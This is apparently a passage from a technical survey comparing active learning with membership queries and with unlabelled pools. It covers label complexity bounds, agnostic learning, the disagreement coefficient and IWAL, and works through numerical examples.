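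Suppose a learner fits a linear classifier in the plane to 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle, each with probability 0.001. A straight line can separate any single point from the other 999, so the true boundary could make one point plus and the rest minus. If the learner can request labels only for these points, each minus it receives rules out only one candidate for the plus point. In the worst case, it has to request nearly all the labels to get an error below 0.001. In general, it needs on the order of 1/ε labels to reach an error of ε, which is no better than passive learning.

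A learner that can invent points can query outside the circle. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and the boundary is a straight line just inside the plus point, at right angles to the radius there. A query at distance R from the centre then returns plus if the direction of the plus point is within an angle w of the query's direction, where cos w is almost exactly 1/R. For R = 1.41, w is 45°, and for very large R it is nearly 90°. The learner can therefore test whether the plus point lies in any arc of up to half the circle. It can find the point in at most ten queries by starting several hundred radii away, where one query halves the candidates, and moving closer as the remaining arc shrinks.

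Wang and Dughmi prove that this works for every linear classifier in the plane and every distribution of points, using on the order of log(1/ε) labels. Their learner uses the fact that if several points share a label, so does everything in the region they enclose. It picks a central point and two axes that divide the unlabelled sample into four parts, each with a fixed share of the points. A constant number of queries then determines the labels of a constant fraction of the sample, and the learner repeats the process on the rest. Earlier researchers had proved logarithmic rates in any number of dimensions with more complicated arguments.

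The advantage comes from the class of linear classifiers, which links labels on the circle to labels elsewhere in the plane. Intervals on a line have no such structure. Suppose a predictor labels points plus inside some interval and minus outside it, and the true interval contains just one of 1,000 evenly spaced points. Every query outside that interval returns minus, so inventing points does not help, and both kinds of learner need on the order of 1/ε labels. For thresholds, at the other extreme, binary search over a pool already needs only on the order of log(1/ε) labels.

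For pools in this noise-free setting, the star number determines exactly which classes are easy. It is the largest number of points for which some labelling in the class can be changed at any one point, with the others left alone, and still belong to the class. If the star number is finite, order log(1/ε) labels are enough. If it is infinite, as it is for points on a circle, the worst case needs at least order 1/ε. Nobody has found the corresponding test for invented points. Wang and Dughmi show that one natural candidate fails by constructing a class in which two well-chosen labels can confirm a correct answer, but finding those two points takes far more than log(1/ε) queries. They conjecture that a class is easy exactly when a fixed number of queries can always halve the labellings still possible.

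### When a large pool is as good

The points on the circle are a bad pool because none of them lies where the learner would like to ask. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, gives two conditions under which a large enough pool does as well as invented points, again without label noise. The main result concerns halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, so only a point's direction affects its label. The conditions are:

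- no flat surface through the origin contains a positive share of the points;
- every range of directions, however narrow, has a positive probability of containing a point or the mirror image of one.

In d dimensions, the learner then needs on the order of d log³d · log(d/(εδ)) labels, where δ is the permitted failure probability. This bound is within a factor of log³d of the best possible dependence on d and ε, and it holds for every distribution that meets the conditions. A version of the result covers boundaries that do not pass through the origin, provided the points can fall anywhere and no flat surface contains a positive share of them. A normal distribution meets both requirements.

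The learner runs an algorithm designed for invented points. Whenever the algorithm requests a label in some direction, the learner waits for an unlabelled point close to that direction and requests its label instead. If a point arrives close to the opposite direction, the learner can use that point and reverse its label. The second condition guarantees that a suitable point eventually arrives. The substitute has the right label unless the boundary passes between it and the requested direction. The first condition lets the learner calculate, from unlabelled points alone, how close the substitute must be. Sharma also had to change the original algorithm so that it tolerates wrong labels very near the boundary.

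Without the second condition, the problem of points on a curve returns. Sharma places small clusters along a parabola so that a halfspace can separate any one of them from the rest. With 1,000 clusters and a target error of 0.00025, a pool learner needs at least 500 labels, however many unlabelled points it has, while 11 invented queries are enough. The first condition matters because an arbitrarily small tilt of the boundary can change the labels of points that lie exactly on it, so no fixed degree of closeness is safe.

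Picking query points from existing data can require a very large number of unlabelled points. If all directions are equally likely, a random direction in three dimensions falls within one degree of a given direction or its opposite about once in 6,600 draws, and in ten dimensions about once in 26 quadrillion. Other algorithms need only about d/ε unlabelled points for evenly distributed directions, apart from logarithmic factors. In general, though, no fixed number of unlabelled points is enough. Sharma proves that for any number fixed in advance, in three or more dimensions, some distribution meets both conditions and still forces the learner to request at least 1/(10ε) labels. The proof adds a thin spread of points to the clusters. For a learner with a million unlabelled points, the spread has a total probability of one in 100 million, so the learner will almost certainly see only the clusters.

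This distribution depends on the budget, so the theorem doesn't imply that any single distribution makes every finite pool inadequate. For many standard distributions, the disadvantage is moderate. Suppose the points follow a log-concave distribution, a family that includes the normal, and the boundary passes through their mean. Then, for a given dimension, a budget fixed in advance keeps the number of labels within a power of log(1/ε).

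### Rare labels in many dimensions

Moving the boundary away from the mean makes pools much less effective, even for normally distributed points. Let r be the share of points with the rarer label. A learner needs about 1/r random labels to find its first rare point. When the dimension d is large, two random points are almost at right angles as seen from the origin, so one rare point gives little information about where to find the next. The learner has a good idea of the boundary's direction only after finding about d rare points.

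Diakonikolas and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that a learner with a pool of m points needs about d/(r log m) labels to reach an error of r/2, ignoring further logarithmic factors. To do much better than passive learning, it needs a pool that grows exponentially with a power of d. A learner that may invent points can explore around the first rare point and needs only about 1/r + d labels, again ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 1,000 and r = 0.001, that is 1,000,000/log m labels with a pool and 2,000 with invented points. Sharma combines the two results for the normal distribution. A pool learner can learn from few labels in these cases, but it must then inspect a number of unlabelled points that grows roughly exponentially in 1/ε.

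The 2026 paper proves the same kind of gap for ReLU regression. This is notable because regression is the usual subject of optimal design, and restricting the learner to a pool made little difference in the straight-line example. In linear regression, nearly every label carries information about the slope. But a ReLU is zero on one side of its boundary, and labels there give little information about its slope on the other side. Suppose there are 100 dimensions, no noise, and a ReLU that is nonzero on 1% of points. A learner that labels random points needs about 10,000 of them to collect 100 nonzero labels. A learner that may invent points needs about 100 to find the first nonzero label, and can then collect the rest by querying points close to it.

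Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a pool learner again needs about d/(r log m) labels, where r is now the share of nonzero predictions, even if a ReLU fits every label exactly. Their algorithm needs about 1/r + d invented queries, and its guarantee allows for arbitrary labels. Both figures leave out logarithmic factors, which could cancel much of the difference in an example this small.

### Labels where no data fall

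Invented points are riskier when the class is misspecified, because the learner can end up relying on the class being right in places where the data provide no evidence for it. If some halfspace labels every point correctly, a learner can find the rare label quickly by requesting labels extremely far from the origin. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that this strategy fails with even a tiny amount of noise. Normally distributed points almost never fall that far out, so the labels there can all be wrong without noticeably raising the best-in-class error. The search on the circle has the same weakness, since its first query is hundreds of radii away from any real point.

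An agnostic learner therefore has to search where test points fall, and it needs about 1/r labels to find the first rare point. The 2025 paper suggests using a few random examples with the rare label if the learner already has them, perhaps from an old data set. The learner can then skip the search and needs only about d further queries, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### People could not label the invented images

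Whoever supplies the labels must also be able to label an invented point. Baum and Lang tested a query method for neural networks on artificial problems whose correct labels came from another network with random weights. On the larger problems, standard training without queries had stalled after 150 hours of computing, with only 90% of the training examples classified correctly.

In 1992 the same two researchers reported trying the method on handwritten digits, with people as labellers. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describe what went wrong. The algorithm was looking for the boundary between two digits, so a typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were very inconsistent. Angluin and colleagues add that, according to studies in cognitive psychology, people are usually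 inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends.

They propose letting the labeller answer "I don't know". If people cannot label a point, the final classifier's label for it should not matter either, so they allow the learner to give such points any label. For certain classes of logical formulas, they give efficient algorithms that tolerate a limited number of these answers.

The digit experiment is evidence against inventing query points when humans do the labelling, but not when instruments or simulators do. Picking from a pool can cause the same problem, because an active learner picks the most ambiguous items it can find. The problem is milder, though, because a pool of real digits contains only images that somebody wrote, and most of those were meant to be a particular digit.

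In a middle approach, a generator proposes points and the learner chooses among them. Sharma shows that the first condition can apply to the distribution on which the classifier will be judged, and the second to a different distribution that supplies points for labelling. One proposed use is checking an AI system's reasoning, where a generator produces many intermediate steps and experts judge the validity of some of them. The result assumes that a linear boundary in known features perfectly separates valid steps from invalid ones.

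### Why an inventive learner still needs a sample

A pool of unlabelled points drawn from the test distribution shows where accuracy matters. Wang and Dughmi note that without such a sample, or prior knowledge of the distribution, even a learner that can invent points may fail completely, because all the test points could lie in regions it never queried. So they give their learner free access to random unlabelled points. Diakonikolas and colleagues' learners know that the distribution is normal, so they don't need a sample for this purpose.

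Inventing points can reduce the number of labels a learner needs from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε), although the number of unlabelled points remains at least of order 1/ε. Freund, Seung and colleagues cite a result by Eisenberg and Rivest that constructed queries cannot reduce the number of examples needed for a guarantee of this kind. That result does not contradict the savings on the circle, because it counts the random points a learner must draw, whether or not it requests their labels.

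A sample matters most when the class is misspecified, because the best member of the class then depends on where the test points are. A pool already provides that information, which helps explain why agnostic learners usually work with pools or streams. But a learner could use the information in the pool and still invent its queries, so this is not a reason to label only points from the pool.

### Measuring the same point twice

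Beygelzimer and colleagues saw repetition as another sign of the difference between the two fields. Repeating a measurement helps a designer because it averages out noise. If each measurement has independent noise of variance σ², the mean of k measurements at one point has variance σ²/k.

Repeating a measurement helps only if the second result can differ from the first. Allen-Zhu and colleagues allow repeated measurements if the noise is independent each time, but note that an image's label is unlikely to change on a second request. A designer who measures one photograph 100 times may pay for 100 labels and get only as much information as one label provides. Their algorithm therefore accepts a cap on how often it may choose each point. In the straight-line example with a pool of 1,000 points, a cap of one reduced precision by less than 3%, because the design could use neighbouring points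 instead of repeating the same ones.

Many practical cases are in between. Suppose that a medical measurement has variance 1, half from the instrument and half from lasting differences between people with the same attributes. Averaging ten measurements of one person reduces the variance only to 0.55, because repetition reduces only the noise that changes from one measurement to the next. Averaging one measurement from each of ten such people reduces it to 0.1.

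Angluin and colleagues make the same distinction for wrong answers. If each answer is wrong with probability 20%, independently of the others, the majority of five answers is wrong 5.8% of the time and the majority of fifteen only 0.4%. If the errors are persistent, so that the same question always gets the same answer, repeating a question gives no new information. The learner must then ask about different but related points and use the class to detect contradictions among the answers.

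Beygelzimer and colleagues rely on repetition in a proof, despite remarking in the same paper that it makes no sense in agnostic learning from a stream. To derive a lower bound on the number of labels, they construct a distribution with only a few distinct locations. At one location, the label is always plus. At each of the others, either plus or minus is slightly more likely, and the learner has to find out which.

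With 25 locations, a best-in-class error of 10% and a permitted excess error of 1%, the first location has 76% of the probability and each of the other 24 has 1%. At those 24, the more likely label has a probability of 58%. A learner needs about 144 labels at one location before the difference between 58% and 50% amounts to two standard errors. If it could request only one label at each location, it would do little better than guessing. The proof uses the term "heavily queried" for locations where the learner has requested many labels.

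The remark and the proof are compatible if "the same point" means the same item. In their setting, each item in the stream arrives with its label already drawn, so asking for it twice would return the same answer. But a later item can have the same attributes and a newly drawn label, just as two patients with identical records can have different diagnoses. The 2025 paper on halfspaces makes the same distinction in its definitions. In a pool, each item has one hidden label, whereas an invented query returns a fresh random label each time. Whether repeating a query can produce a new label thus depends on how labels are generated, not on whether the learner assumes a model.

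An agnostic learner still has a good practical reason to prefer new points to repeated labels. Suppose that a classifier is never wrong on half of all points and is wrong 20% of the time on the other half, so its error is 10%. If a learner estimates this error from n random points with one label each, the variance is 0.09/n. If it instead uses a fifth as many points with five independent labels each, the variance is 0.13/n, so it needs 44% more labels for the same precision. Repeating labels in a random sample never reduces this variance, because a new point averages out the noise equally well and also gives information about the classifier's error at another location. If unlabelled points are free, repetition can help only when a few particular locations matter, as in the lower-bound construction and in an optimal design.

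## How many labels each approach saves

Optimal design saves a fixed share of labels. For a straight line, the endpoint design needs a third fewer labels than evenly spread points at any level of precision. Dropping the assumption that the model is correct increases the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor in the worst case. Active learning for classification can save many more labels, but its savings depend far more on whether the hypothesis class contains a perfect predictor.

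### Thresholds without noise

Suppose that points are uniform between 0 and 1 and that some cut-off classifies all of them correctly. After n random labels, the gap between the highest point labelled −1 and the lowest labelled +1 is about 2/n wide, and its midpoint misses the true cut-off by 1/(2n) on average. A passive learner therefore needs on the order of 1/ε labels for an error of ε, while binary search needs only on the order of log(1/ε). An average error of 0.001 requires 500 random labels or 8 chosen ones, and an average error of one in a million requires 500,000 or 18.

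No learner can do much better than binary search. There are at most 2^k different sequences of k plus-or-minus labels, so a learner that sees k labels can return at most 2^k different cut-offs. Guaranteeing an error of 0.001 requires at least 500 possible cut-offs, and therefore at least nine labels. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) credits a general version of this limit to Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis, who studied learners that may ask any yes-or-no question.

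### When the best predictor makes mistakes

Let h be the best-in-class error and ε the permitted excess error. Let d be the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds, 2 for intervals, and k + 1 for linear classifiers with k attributes.

In 2006 Kääriäinen proved that, for any class, under some distribution an active learner must request on the order of h²/ε² labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues raised this bound to order dh²/ε² for classes with d above 1 and h between 2ε and 1/4.

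Their proof uses the construction with one heavily weighted location and several light ones, described earlier in connection with repeated measurements. Take d = 10, h = 0.1 and ε = 0.02. One location has 72% of the probability, and its label is always plus. Each of the other nine has 3.1%, and its more likely label, which may be plus or minus, has a probability of 64%. The class can label the ten locations in any combination, so a label at one location gives no information about the others. The argument has three steps:

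1. Choosing the less likely label at a light location adds about 0.9 percentage points to the error. With a permitted excess of 2 points, the learner can afford two such mistakes but not three.
2. At a single location, the learner needs about 49 labels before the difference between 64% and 50% amounts to two standard errors.
3. Nine locations with 49 labels each make 441 labels. With far fewer, most locations get too few labels, however the learner distributes them, and it is likely to make at least three mistakes.

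In general, the light locations have a combined probability of about 2h when ε is small, and the more likely label has an advantage of order ε/h. Each of the d − 1 light locations then needs on the order of h²/ε² labels.

A passive learner has the same problem, but 72% of its labels come from the heavy location, where they are useless. To collect an average of 49 labels at each light location, it needs about 1,575 labels, or 3.6 times as many as the active learner. The general lower bound for passive learning is of order dh/ε². Without constants, the two formulas give 250 labels for active learning and 2,500 for passive learning. This would be a tenfold saving, much more than the 3.6-fold saving in the example that proves the bound.

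The constants in the proof are also too weak for planning an experiment. With the constant that Beygelzimer and colleagues use, their theorem rules out only learners that use three labels or fewer in this example. The theorem does show how the number of labels grows. If h is fixed, halving the excess error quadruples the number of labels, as in passive learning, whereas binary search without noise needs only one more label. For thresholds with h = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, Kääriäinen's bound is of order 10,000 labels, compared with about ten when h is zero.

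As in the earlier example of a coefficient limited to +1 or −1, this growth occurs because the learner has to find out which way a coin is biased. Linear regression with unrestricted coefficients avoids it.

The number of labels that passive learning needs is now known up to a constant factor. In *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026) construct a passive learner that needs on the order of dh/ε² + d/ε labels, which matches the known lower bound for every value of h. In the example, the two terms are 2,500 and 500. The constant in their error bound is 200 million, so someone who used the bound to choose the number of labels would collect more than 10²⁰.

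### The disagreement coefficient

For a long time, the known upper bounds for agnostic active learning were larger than the lower bound by a factor called the disagreement coefficient. Let B(r) be the set of predictors that disagree with the best one on at most a share r of all points. Let DIS(r) be the disagreement region of that set. In the form that Sharma uses, the coefficient is

θ = the supremum over r > ε of P(DIS(r))/r.

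For thresholds on uniform points, B(r) contains the cut-offs within r of the best one. They disagree on an interval of width 2r, so θ is 2. For intervals, θ can be much larger. Suppose the best predictor labels points plus only inside an interval of width 0.01. A predictor that uses a tiny interval anywhere else disagrees with it on barely more than 1% of points. For r just above 0.01, the disagreement region is then the whole line, so θ is about 100 if ε is below 0.01. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that, for linear classifiers, points spread evenly over a sphere, and losses that change smoothly with the prediction, θ grows at most as the square root of the number of dimensions.

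The role of θ is easier to see after a simpler case, in which a learner only has to choose between two predictors, each with an error of about h. Wherever they disagree, one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most about 2h of all points. An active learner can take all its labels from that region. The difference in overall error is at most 2h times the difference inside the region, so the learner only needs to measure the difference inside to within ε/(2h), which takes on the order of h²/ε² labels. A passive learner needs on the order of h/ε² labels, because only a fraction of about 2h of them fall in the region. The active learner's extra factor of h comes from this difference.

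With many predictors in contention, each pair may disagree in a different place. All the predictors within 2h of the best one can together disagree on 2θh of the points. If the learner samples evenly from this larger region, only about one label in θ helps it compare any particular pair, so it needs about θ times as many labels. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* gives the resulting bound for disagreement-based methods as

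θd(h²/ε² + log(1/ε)), up to constants.

In the example with d = 10, the leading term of this bound is 500 labels if θ is 2. If θ is 10, it is 2,500, which saves nothing over passive learning. For the thin interval, with h = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, θ is 50 and the leading term is again 2,500, but passive learning needs only about 500 labels because d is 2. The bound is useless in this case, since the learner could label points at random instead.

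### How many labels IWAL requests

IWAL's label bound shows the same factor. With 0–1 loss, IWAL requests a label only if the surviving predictors disagree, so the bound has to limit the size of the disagreement region. After t points, each survivor's error is at most h + 2Δ, where Δ is the slack in the elimination rule. A survivor and the best predictor disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 2h + 2Δ of the points. By the definition of θ, the disagreement region then has probability at most θ(2h + 2Δ). Adding this up over T points gives at most

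2θ(hT + ΣΔ)

labels on average, where the sum runs over the T steps.

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove a version that also covers other losses. With a suitably generalised θ, the expected number of labels is at most

4θK(hT + O(√(T ln(|H|T/δ)))).

A change in the prediction can alter the loss by different amounts under the two possible labels, and K is the largest ratio between those amounts. K is 1 for 0–1 loss. For logistic loss with predictions between −B and B, it is at most 1 + e^B, or about 21 when B = 3. For hinge loss, another common choice, K is infinite and the theorem gives no bound.

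Here T is the number of points the learner sees, whether or not it requests their labels. A passive learner needs about dh/ε² points to reach an excess error of ε. For that T, hT equals dh²/ε², the same order as the lower bound, so no active learner can avoid this term in the worst case. The rest of the bound can be much larger. For 100 predictors with θ = 2, a failure probability of 0.05 and a million points, the 0–1 version gives about 140,000 labels if h is zero and 540,000 if h is 0.1. With 10,000 points, this bound exceeds the number of points even if h is zero.

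IWAL can also save labels where the theorem gives no bound. In one example with squared error, where K is again infinite, almost all the points lie at the origin and the rest at one other location. The class consists of linear functions without an intercept, so every predictor gives 0 at the origin. All predictors therefore have the same loss there, and IWAL requests no labels for points at the origin. If 1% of points are at the other location, IWAL needs 1% as many labels as a passive learner. A designer who assumed a linear model would also take every measurement at the other location.

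### A saving for every class

In 2025, Hanneke proved that active learning helps with every class, which had been an open question for about two decades. He showed that the leading term of the optimal label count contains neither θ nor any similar factor, and is always smaller than the passive term by a factor proportional to h. The passive term is of order dh/ε², so the active one is of order dh²/ε², which matches the lower bound of Beygelzimer and colleagues.

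*Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes the strategy behind this result as isolating regions of high variance while gradually pruning the class, and adapts it to passive learning. The paper's algorithm looks for pairs of nearly optimal predictors that disagree on many points, and moves those points to a separate region.

A short calculation shows why such a region stays small. Suppose two predictors are each wrong on 10% of all points and disagree on 8%. Exactly one of them is wrong at each disputed point, and their total errors are equal, so each is wrong on half the disputed points, or 4% of all points. Each predictor's other errors, 6% of all points, lie outside the disputed region. If the learner sets the disputed points aside, the class still contains a predictor whose remaining errors make up only 6% of all points. Each later removal reduces this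 figure by about half the probability removed. The figure starts at h and cannot fall below zero, so the learner sets aside at most about 2h of the points, however many pairs it finds.

The learner can then concentrate its labels on the separate region. Because the region is small, this takes on the order of dh²/ε² labels, as in the comparison of two predictors. Outside the region, the remaining good predictors nearly agree, so comparing them takes fewer labels. If each pair of them disagrees there on at most about ε of the points, on the order of d/ε further labels are enough, apart from logarithmic factors.

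The d/ε term matters for realistic tolerances, and no algorithm can remove it for every class. Learning intervals, for example, takes on the order of 1/ε labels even without noise. With d = 10, h = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the d/ε term is 500, twice the leading term of 250. The total of 750 is a quarter of the 3,000 labels for passive learning, instead of a tenth. The leading term is larger only when ε is below h², which is 0.01 here.

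Hanneke's theorem therefore guarantees a saving for every class when h is above zero and ε is small enough, but the saving can be modest. If the best predictor is wrong 30% of the time, a factor proportional to h reduces the number of labels only slightly.

### What an assumption about the noise buys

The lower bound applies to the worst distribution with a given h, and other distributions can require far fewer labels. Suppose that each label is independently wrong with probability 10%. For thresholds, h is again 0.1. At each step of binary search, the learner can request seven labels from neighbouring points and follow the majority, which is wrong only 0.27% of the time. Ten steps take 70 labels and narrow the cut-off to an interval of width 1/1024, with a failure probability below 3%.

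Tsybakov noise is a more flexible assumption. It allows some labels to be close to a coin toss but limits how many. The share of points where the probability of a plus is within t of one half is at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)), for some α between 0 and 1. If α is close to 1, very few points are highly ambiguous, and as α approaches 0 the restriction disappears. If points are uniform and the probability of a plus rises linearly and crosses one half at the best cut-off, then α is 1/2.

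Hanneke and colleagues prove that the best passive learner under this assumption needs on the order of d/ε^(2−α) labels. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* gives an upper bound of order θd/ε^(2−2α) labels for disagreement-based active learners, ignoring logarithmic factors. For thresholds with α = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, these formulas give 1,000 labels for passive learning and 200 for active learning.

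The assumption is stronger than its name suggests. Hanneke and colleagues' definition requires the class to contain the classifier that always gives the more likely label, so the class must be well-specified for classification. The faster rate therefore comes partly from an assumption that agnostic learning was meant to avoid. This assumption is still weaker than the designer's, because it leaves the probability of each label largely unrestricted.

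### Competing with the best learner for the same data

The bounds so far concern hard cases, but a user has a particular class and a particular distribution of points. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, therefore compare their algorithm with the best one for the same class and distribution. Let m* be the number of labels the best algorithm needs to reach the target error, however the points are labeled, as long as some predictor in the class has error within a stated limit. Their algorithm needs at most on the order of m* log|H| labels for a class with |H| members, and they prove that improving on the logarithmic factor is NP-hard in general.

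The algorithm gives every predictor a weight and repeats four steps:

1. For each point, add up the weights of the predictors that answer plus and of those that answer minus. The smaller share measures how informative a label there would be.
2. Choose a set of points for which this share is large.
3. Draw one of them at random and request its label.
4. Reduce the weight of every predictor that the label contradicts by about 1%.

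Because the points are drawn at random, an opponent cannot predict where a few wrong labels would mislead the learner. Each mistake reduces a predictor's weight only slightly, so the best predictor can recover from its mistakes, whereas binary search would discard it after one.

The best predictor may at first lose weight relative to a worse one. In an example with eight points, the true labels are minus on the first four and plus on the last four. Predictor A predicts plus everywhere. Predictor B predicts plus on the first four points and minus on the last four. Predictor C predicts plus only on the fifth, sixth and seventh points, so it is the best, with one mistake. Suppose A starts with 90% of the weight, B with nearly all the rest, and C with one millionth. The learner first requests labels from the last four points, where A and B disagree. A is right on all four and C on only three,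 so C loses weight relative to A. But B loses weight much faster, and once its weight is small enough, the learner requests labels where A and C disagree. Price and Zhou had to modify the algorithm to ensure progress in such cases. When a group of similar predictors holds most of the weight, the modified algorithm counts only half of that weight in choosing points.

The guarantee applies only if ε is at least a constant multiple of h, so the returned predictor's error may be several times the best one's. This condition excludes the range in which the term dh²/ε² becomes large. The guarantee also requires the learner to know the distribution of points and be able to request a label for any of them. Price and Zhou leave open how well their results carry over to a finite pool.

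### What caution costs when the class is right

An agnostic learner can waste labels when the class contains a perfect predictor, because it doesn't assume one exists. Price and Zhou give an example with 1,024 predictors and 1,034 points. Each predictor answers plus on only one of the first 1,024 points, a different one for each predictor, and its answers on the last ten points give its number in binary. If one of the predictors is perfect, the labels of those last ten points are enough to identify it.

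A disagreement-based method starts by sampling evenly from all 1,034 points, without favoring the last ten, because every point is in the disagreement region. A minus on one of the first 1,024 points rules out a single predictor. To rule out more, the learner must draw either one of the last ten points or the one point among the first 1,024 that has a plus. On average, this first happens at about the 86th label.

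That waste comes from sampling evenly, and an algorithm can tolerate noise without it. Price and Zhou's algorithm queries the ten informative points, because the predictors are evenly split there.

Loose error bounds also increase the number of labels requested. For a class of 100 thresholds with a perfect member, binary search finds that member with seven labels. IWAL would request labels for nearly all of the first 186 points before its slack, calculated earlier for a class of this size, was small enough to eliminate any threshold.

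The cost can be much lower if the algorithm is better suited to the problem. For thresholds, Price and Zhou's algorithm needs on the order of

log(1/(εδ)) · log(log(1/ε)/δ)

labels if ε is at least a constant multiple of h, where δ is the permitted failure probability. With ε = 0.001, δ = 0.05 and logarithms to base 2, this is about 110, ignoring constants, compared with ten for binary search. For a user who is not sure that the class is right, this may be a reasonable price.

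The number of extra labels needed when the learner assumes nothing therefore depends on how h compares with ε. If h is well below ε, the extra labels protect against a problem that would have done little harm. If h is above ε, a learner that assumes the class contains a perfect predictor uses fewer labels but may return a bad predictor, as binary search did in the earlier example with a narrow strip of unusual labels.

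### Savings in experiments

Beygelzimer and colleagues' tests with decision trees, described earlier, offer a rough check on the theory. If the number of labels is roughly proportional to h, data sets with higher error should need a larger share of labels. This was broadly true of the five benchmark data sets, but other factors also mattered. The learner requested almost twice as large a share of the labels on the letter data as on the adult data, although the two had nearly the same error. The test settings also forced the learner to request labels for about 19% of the points regardless of the data, so these experiments could not have shown a very large saving.

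Worst-case bounds may also understate what a good algorithm saves. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) notes that the label bound for its algorithm includes only the saving from never requesting labels outside the disagreement region. Inside the region, the algorithm also requests labels less often where they would give little information about the best predictor, and the bound does not include this saving.

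The same paper compared the agnostic algorithms of its time in experiments and found that they typically did better than passive learning, by a margin that depended on their tuning. Comparing several settings on a new task takes additional labels, which can use up part of the saving.
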